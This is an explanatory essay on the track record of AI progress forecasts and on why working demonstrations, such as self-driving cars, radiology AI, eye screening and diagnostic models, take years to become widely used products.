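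Failures are also more memorable when the forecaster was famous and the date was close. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases in detail, but choosing cases by fame is a poor way to find typical ones. Cautious forecasts are often too vague to become famous failures. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that forecasts of ten years or more, in general, were often too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to judge the others could be hard to find.

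Asking many people the same precise questions in advance avoids some of these problems, though some questions remain open for years. By June 2023, 69 of 111 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus ran on AI progress from 2019 had answers (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

### What researchers predicted in 2016

The best long-running evidence of this type comes from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works. In 2016 it asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. About six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected nine of the tasks to be possible by then, and judged that ten were.

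He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21. Making all their predicted waiting times 50 percent longer would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them by a similar factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So their forecasts had no clear overall bias toward optimism or pessimism.

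A score of 0.21 is respectable but not impressive, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would become possible could have given each one a 31 percent chance and scored about the same. The researchers got the overall pace right without knowing that, but they were much less accurate about which tasks would come first. Progress was faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Their median forecast was five and a half years for folding laundry as well as a person and ten years for writing simple Python programs. By February 2023, machines could write the programs but still couldn't fold laundry as well as people.

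Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI are much less consistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

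Small changes to the question also had large effects. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave a median answer 20 years away, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of only 30 percent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the questions and found that the median researcher gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of researchers' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

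The forecasts also change quickly. The 2047 forecast was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. But researchers had begun to expect faster progress before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

### Results that came decades early

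Unlike Simon's, the longest forecasts in the 2016 survey were too pessimistic. Researchers expected a machine to take 35 years, until 2051, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers also expected it to take 50 years for machines to routinely discover and prove theorems worthy of top journals, which now looks decades too long given the AI proofs of 2026.

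Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress over shorter periods. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50 percent in June 2022.

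In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it about 9 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These examples are as selective as the failures of the 1960s, because people remember them for being surprising. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tested forecasts more broadly and found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. However, a one-year forecast is easier than a 35-year one, and these forecasters already expected rapid progress.

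Armstrong and Sotala suggested that forecasts can be far off in both directions because people are fairly good at predicting "grind", steady work with plenty of money and effort behind it, but bad at predicting insight. Their example of something almost impossible to date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came with the help of AI in November 2026. A forecaster who thinks AI needs only more computing power can extrapolate a trend, but one who thinks it needs a fundamental breakthrough can't date it that way.

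### How Brooks keeps score

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review it every year until 2050. Many readers considered him a pessimist, but after eight years he concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he had been "a little too optimistic".

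His best AI prediction was that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published its main ideas. He counts this as a success because large language models took off in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, which are built on deep learning.

His forecasts about robots were less accurate. He had hoped to see a laboratory robot carry a package from a van into a house by about 2025, but none had done so by the start of 2026. He also thinks he was too optimistic about conversational agents with long-term memory. That judgment seems harsh, since chatbots could by then save facts about a user and bring them up in later conversations.

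Brooks's scoring makes caution look better than it is. Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens too soon. In July 2026, he settled seven more predictions early and left 19 open (Brooks 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). One of the seven was that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028. He marked it correct because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one such task, and a prediction of "no earlier than 2100" would have been marked correct for the same reason. He also said, however, that he had been far too optimistic about research funding.

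### Capability and deployment

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that research, publicity, large-scale use and economic change each move at a different pace, and he blames many bad forecasts on people assuming that one will move at the pace of another. If he is right, forecasts of how widely people will use AI should be less accurate than forecasts of what it can do, and should tend to be too optimistic.

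| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Laundry folding (researchers, 2016) | About 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Too early |
| Half of MATH problems (forecasters, 2021) | 2025 | 2022 | 3 years too late |
| Simple Python programs (researchers, 2016) | 2026 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years too late |
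| Putnam competition (researchers, 2016) | 2051 | 2025 | 26 years too late |
| **Deployment and public response** | | | |
| AI revenue (forecasters, for 2025) | Median forecast | Higher | Too cautious |
| Public attention to AI (forecasters, for 2025) | Median forecast | Lower | Too high |

The capability forecasts are not reliably more accurate. Early ones were too optimistic about nearly everything, but since about 2016 they have often been too cautious about text, code and mathematics and too optimistic about physical skills.

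Deployment forecasts have more often been too early than too late, as they were for speech products and self-driving cars. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters for 2025 had underestimated revenue growth. Revenue can grow quickly when customers only need to open an app or connect to an existing service, whereas a robot or car has to be manufactured, approved and maintained. Revenue measures spending rather than the number of people who rely on AI, so its growth doesn't show that AI use spread faster than expected.

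### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. The group's model at the time predicted that AI would match the best human programmers in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, the group released a new version that moved this forecast to 2032, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to research (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

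*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75 percent, which still meant the original scenario had been too fast. Yet by the spring Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had moved his median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made only slight changes.

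The largest change followed a November 5 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, after an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of tests. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. That is 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

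Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

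Others also moved their forecasts earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though many skeptics remained. The trend began before METR's report. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found in a survey that spring that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

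These revisions show that forecasters were surprised, but not that the earlier dates were too late, because the predicted events haven't happened. Several revisions also relied on the same report, so they are not independent evidence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under different assumptions. The public version concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but left out the evidence for this. Most of the tests in the index had clear goals and checkable answers, so faster improvement on them may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended research.

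The AI Futures Project also defends older forecasts that extrapolated from computing power. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. The group considers these dates impressive, but its judgment depends partly on its own expectation that such AI will arrive soon. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

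The group's forecast for 2027 can be checked much sooner than most forecasts of human-level AI, but the result may still be unclear. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, and the forecast will no longer apply if developers deliberately slow down.

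## Why do working demonstrations fail to become products?

Andrej Karpathy, who took charge of self-driving at Tesla a few years later, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's experimental cars in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it drove perfectly and he thought a product was very close. Google's project, since renamed Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, in a few suburbs of Phoenix. In late 2026 its cars carry passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, but California has banned them from its freeways.

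### Chosen conditions and rare cases

The Georgetown team chose its Russian sentences, and people who demonstrate a self-driving car can likewise choose the test conditions. They can wait for good weather and drive the route beforehand, but customers will use the car at night, in the rain and in ways nobody tried.

A short trial also misses rare events. If a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, a 100-mile demonstration has a 99 percent chance of passing without one. A thousand such cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would make 20 dangerous mistakes a day.

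Proving that a system is safe enough can take longer than building it. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American traffic death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same death rate, their chance of driving m miles without a death would be exp(−1.09m/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles, so the cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. After any important change to the software, the earlier miles might no longer count as evidence.

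### Errors that compound

Long jobs give a system many chances to fail. If a job has n steps, and each one succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, the chance of finishing without an error is pⁿ. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step job without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent.

The formula is too pessimistic if the system can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose each step goes wrong 1 percent of the time, but a check catches and fixes nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 37 to 90 percent, even though the system still makes errors at the same rate.

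Errors may also cluster. If 1 percent of steps still fail overall, but all the failures occur in one job out of ten, then 10 percent of the steps in those jobs go wrong. Nearly all of those jobs fail, while the other 90 percent of jobs finish without an error. A company that can recognize the difficult jobs in advance can refuse them and sell a reliable service for the rest. Robotaxi companies do something like this when they limit their cars to certain streets.

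### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99 percent of the time has two. He says each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, although it removes far fewer failures than the last.

| Success rate per step | One failure in | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
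|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99.9% |

An audience cannot see most of this progress. If a system succeeds 99 percent of the time, someone who watches ten attempts has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the chance is 99 percent. The two systems look equally good in a demonstration, but the second may have taken years more engineering.

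Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a system with one nine would need roughly seven to ten years to reach five nines. This is a rule of thumb from one engineer who was unsure of his count. The later nines could easily take longer, because each rare situation may need its own fix, but they could also come faster if one improvement handles many situations at once.

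Patel suggested that using today's general models in a new field might be like moving a working self-driving car to another city. Much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, he argued, and these models already have both to some degree. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything that touches the physical world. He also thought that the number of nines a product needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A casual programmer can put up with bugs, but a mistake in commercial software might expose the personal data of millions of people.

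### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents uses a 50 percent success rate, which is less than one nine of reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tried AI models on the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against task length and found where it crossed 50 percent. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

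A 27-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labor a model can replace, at a 50 percent success rate, not to how long the model can work alone. METR (2026) made this distinction in a January note on the measure's limits, adding that models usually finish much faster than people do. The measure is also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

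Few employers would give a model work that it fails half the time, unless they could easily tell which half. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80 percent success were about five times shorter than at 50 percent. If the same ratio held today, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent would reach 80 percent only on tasks of up to about five and a half hours.

METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99 percent success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. As a rough estimate, if a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 99 percent horizon is about one sixty-ninth of its 50 percent horizon, or 23 minutes when the 50 percent horizon is 27 hours. The type of curve METR fits gives about 8 minutes instead, given that the 80 percent horizon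 is one-fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

METR's estimates depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. If both changes were that large, a fivefold gap between the two horizons would shrink to about 1.6-fold. So the models may be more dependable on moderately long tasks than the headline figures imply.

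Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels. If so, the 69-fold gap between the 50 and 99 percent horizons would close in about six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. A model released in late 2028 might then do with 99 percent reliability what the best public models of 2026 do half the time. That would be much faster than the progress Karpathy saw at Tesla, but it assumes that the trend continues for two more years and that the tasks have clear goals.

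Ordinary work is often less tidy than the tasks used to test AI agents. METR found that agents' scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. A colleague may still reject code that passes every test. Epoch AI adds that time horizons vary by many orders of magnitude across kinds of task, so it is unsurprising that people still do many jobs that are shorter than the published horizon.

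### Cost, fit and liability

Nobody minds if a demonstration is expensive, but a product has to be worth its price, and the price includes checking and mistakes. Suppose a clerk prepares a document for $100. An AI system drafts it for $5, a colleague spends $20 worth of time checking it, and one draft in 50 still contains a serious error. If such an error costs $1,000, the average cost per document is 5 + 20 + 20, or $45. If it costs $50,000, the average rises to $1,025 with exactly the same system. (The clerk makes mistakes too, which a fair comparison would include.)

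The product also has to fit into work that people already do. Someone has to enter the data, act on the system's answer, and know what to do when it doesn't give one. These tasks can take more time than the product saves, as when a specialist saves ten minutes but a nurse spends an extra fifteen.

Removing the person who checks a system's work changes who is liable for its mistakes. People who use dictation software correct the text themselves and take responsibility for what they send. A company that removes the driver from a taxi has nobody else to blame for a crash, and it needs a regulator's permission and insurance as well as good software. Makers therefore often keep a person in charge long after the demonstration, which limits how much money the product can save.

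### From a cross-country drive to the suburbs of Phoenix

Self-driving cars ran into nearly all of these problems. In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a van that could steer itself slowly along roads. In July 1995, two of its researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles.

The researchers steered for the remaining 1.8 percent, or 51 miles, and operated the gas and brake pedals throughout. They drove mostly on highways, where all the traffic goes the same way and nobody crosses on foot. The trip showed that a computer could follow a lane for hours, which is a small part of driving.

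The US military's research agency, DARPA, then organized races between driverless vehicles. In March 2004, fifteen teams set off on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle went a little over seven miles. The following year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanford University's. In 2007, six finished a race through a mock town on a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. The desert courses had no pedestrians, and for the 2005 race DARPA gave every team a file describing the route two hours before the start, but such progress in under four years still made a product look close.

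Google hired several of the people behind the winning vehicles and began its own self-driving car project in 2009. One early goal was to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and the team achieved it in 2010. Company leaders soon began to give release dates for products.

| Forecast | Date implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
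| Chris Urmson of Google, 2015: his team is committed to making sure his 11-year-old son won't need a license | About 2020 | Teenagers in nearly all of the country still needed one |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| General Motors, 2017: its subsidiary Cruise will launch robotaxis in a big city | 2019 | Cruise began public rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
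| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

The predicted dates for a first service were about three years too early. Forecasts of wide use, such as a million robotaxis, were far less accurate. The forecasters knew the technology well, and Urmson, for example, had led Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007.

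A fatal crash in Arizona showed how a self-driving system that drives well most of the time can fail in a rare case. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at her phone.

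Waymo tested cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads near Phoenix in 2017, but it didn't open its driverless service there to everyone until October 2020. It chose an area with wide suburban streets and little rain, and the service covered only about 50 square miles. Waymo began offering paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023.

Cruise's history shows how much can depend on a single accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within the month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld part of the video of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

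### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo now runs a real product. In October 2026 it opened its service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). But its cars are still concentrated in a few places. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio.

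The most detailed figures come from California's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was a record, and 50 percent more than in September 2025. The third quarter as a whole was more mixed:

| Waymo in California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
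|---|---|---|
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 291 | 201 |

Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in a quarter, so Waymo accounts for about one in every 2,400 miles driven in the state. Karpathy considers self-driving finished only when people no longer need to get a driver's license, and by that standard it has barely begun.

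Rare situations on freeways are the most visible limit. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing signs marking a ramp as closed. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and that another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic a day later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then withdrew from freeways everywhere.

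Such incidents are very rare per mile. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven cases of cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none causing a collision or injury. At the third quarter's pace, Waymo would have driven about 14.5 million miles in California alone during those 40 days, so there was at most one case per 1.3 million miles. An ordinary driver takes about a century to go that far, but Waymo's fleet does it in less than a week, so even a mistake this rare happens every week. Most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the cars must have failed much more often when they did meet one.

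Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, yet the state called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Regulators judge particular kinds of failure as well as the average crash rate, especially failures that could kill road workers and that almost any human driver would avoid.

A software fix does not always solve the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, and said it had already installed a fix. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the fix was installed. That month Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice in one day, once over closed freeway lanes and once over failures to stay stopped for police hand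 signals. Its interim remedy for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo's cars also still need people. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and an average ride of 4.25 miles, roughly 98 percent of rides would need no help. That is below two nines, or 99 percent, although the same cars go about 166,000 miles between collisions. A system's reliability depends on what counts as a failure, and the failures that remote staff handle affect cost more than safety.

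Cost may be the larger obstacle to wide use. Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division contains other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's, and Waymo is expanding into new cities, where it must spend money long before it earns any. But nearly half of its Californian miles earn no fare, and those miles still wear out cars and use remote staff. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas. Investors seem patient, having given Waymo $16 billion in February, and lenders added $5 billion in October.

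### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The most famous forecast in medicine came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading scans looked ideal for a neural network because hospitals had millions of digital images with written reports.

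AI did spread through radiology. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, more than for any other specialty. But that year American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology (Mousa 2025, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*), and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

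Most approved products look for one thing, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Accuracy can also fall sharply at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time for interpretation, it would save 18 percent of a radiologist's working day, and a few years' growth in the number of scans could fill the time saved.

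Liability also gives hospitals good reason to keep a doctor reading every scan, even when the software is accurate. A radiologist who signs a report carries insurance against mistakes, while some American insurers exclude diagnoses made by AI alone.

Breast screening in Sweden shows that AI can take over much of the work when the existing routine duplicates it, since two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this routine or to one in which AI sorted the images and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, and 244 cancers were detected, compared with 203 in the other group. A radiologist still read every image, so the hospitals could reduce the work without asking anyone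 to trust the software alone.

### An accurate model in Thai clinics

Google's eye screening system had problems once nurses in Thailand began using it with patients. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can usually prevent if they find the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only around 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and the results took up to ten weeks. The system, which used deep learning, matched specialists on stored photographs and needed less than ten minutes.

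*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's system for grading eye photographs worked in 11 Thai clinics. In the first months, the system rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 images nurses gave it because they weren't clear enough to grade safely. Google had built it to reject poor images, which is sensible in a laboratory. But some nurses had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and nurses were annoyed when the system rejected pictures in which they could see a healthy eye themselves.

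If pictures of a patient's two eyes were rejected independently, 38 percent of patients would have at least one unusable picture. The real share was probably lower, because a badly lit room tends to spoil both. The rules sent these patients to a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a day off work and a long journey for people who might have nothing wrong with them. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part.

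Clinics also had to upload the images to the system over the internet. On a slow connection, an upload took a minute or more and a line formed. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened only 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

These problems could be fixed, and they don't show that the model was inaccurate. Google's researchers worked with nurses to change the procedure, such as by letting a specialist review doubtful images before the patient had to travel. In a later study of more than 7,600 Thai patients, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7 percent accuracy, about the same as the retina specialists who checked its results. The study showed that the system worked in clinics as well as on stored photographs, six years after Google published its first results.

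### From simulated cases to routine care

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients step by step by asking questions and ordering tests, has produced impressive results but is still a demonstration in this sense. Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026), it was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

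*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how such a test works. One language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO uses another to play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diseases, choosing the next test and arguing against the favorite diagnosis. The human doctors in that study scored only 20 percent, but they had to work without search engines, colleagues or textbooks. The new study made the comparison fairer by allowing reference materials, and the system still outscored the doctors by a wide margin. The emergency cases matter even more, because they suggest that the system's lead isn't limited to medical puzzles.

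The patients, however, were written records. A real patient may be confused, leave out an important symptom or describe it misleadingly, and a real test takes time and can cause harm. The physicians were also generalists working alone. They would normally call a specialist about cases this strange, or wait to see how the illness developed.

Most people who see a doctor don't have a rare disease, so false alarms matter more in a clinic than in a collection of difficult cases. Suppose a system flags 90 percent of seriously ill patients and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If half of the patients are seriously ill, 95 percent of its warnings are correct, but if one in a hundred is seriously ill, only 15 percent of its warnings are correct. The false warnings lead to needless tests and worry.

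Before MAI-DxO or a similar system becomes routine, researchers have to try it on real patients and measure whether they recover sooner or live longer. Regulators have to decide what it may do without a doctor, hospitals have to connect it to their records, and someone has to pay for it and accept the blame for wrong diagnoses. It could enter practice sooner as an adviser to doctors, who would still make the decisions and bear the liability.

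*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a trial covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where half of the clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than the others, but patients in the two groups reported feeling better at about the same rate. At first many of the clinicians with the model ignored its warnings, and the clinics had to coach them and adjust when the warnings appeared.

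## How long does the passage from research to wide use take, and is it getting shorter?

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch, while self-driving cars and medical AI took years to get from convincing demonstrations to limited products. Economists' measurements of how long many older technologies took to spread range from a couple of years to more than a century. Some technologies do spread faster than others, but part of the range comes from economists measuring between different dates.

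### Billion-dollar industries

In 1995 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a chart that traced large computing industries back to the research behind them. Known as the "tire tracks" diagram because of its appearance, it shows the time from early research in universities or companies to the point when an industry passes $1 billion in annual revenue. The council's 2012 update, *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology*, describes incubation periods of "years and even decades". A common rule of thumb is 15 years. Personal computers passed $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s, according to the computer scientist Mark Hill.

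The chart was useful for showing Congress that successful industries depend on publicly funded research. It is weaker evidence about delays, because it includes only research that led to a large industry. In 2005, nobody updating it could have known whether neural networks belonged on it. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a later report in the series, gives no average. It concludes that the time from basic research to commercial impact "varies widely" and that it is hard to predict which research will have that impact quickly.

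### Two centuries of inventions

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It measures the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in each country, even if few people there use it yet. The average lag was 47 years, revised to 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

They estimated most of these dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use grows steeply just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted the technology recently. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers.

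*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies, including several recent ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of the results.

| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
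| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of the shortening comes from the choice of starting dates. The measured period for solar power starts with a silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, and the one for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype. But the period for 4G starts when customers in Norway could already buy it, which leaves out all the research and development.

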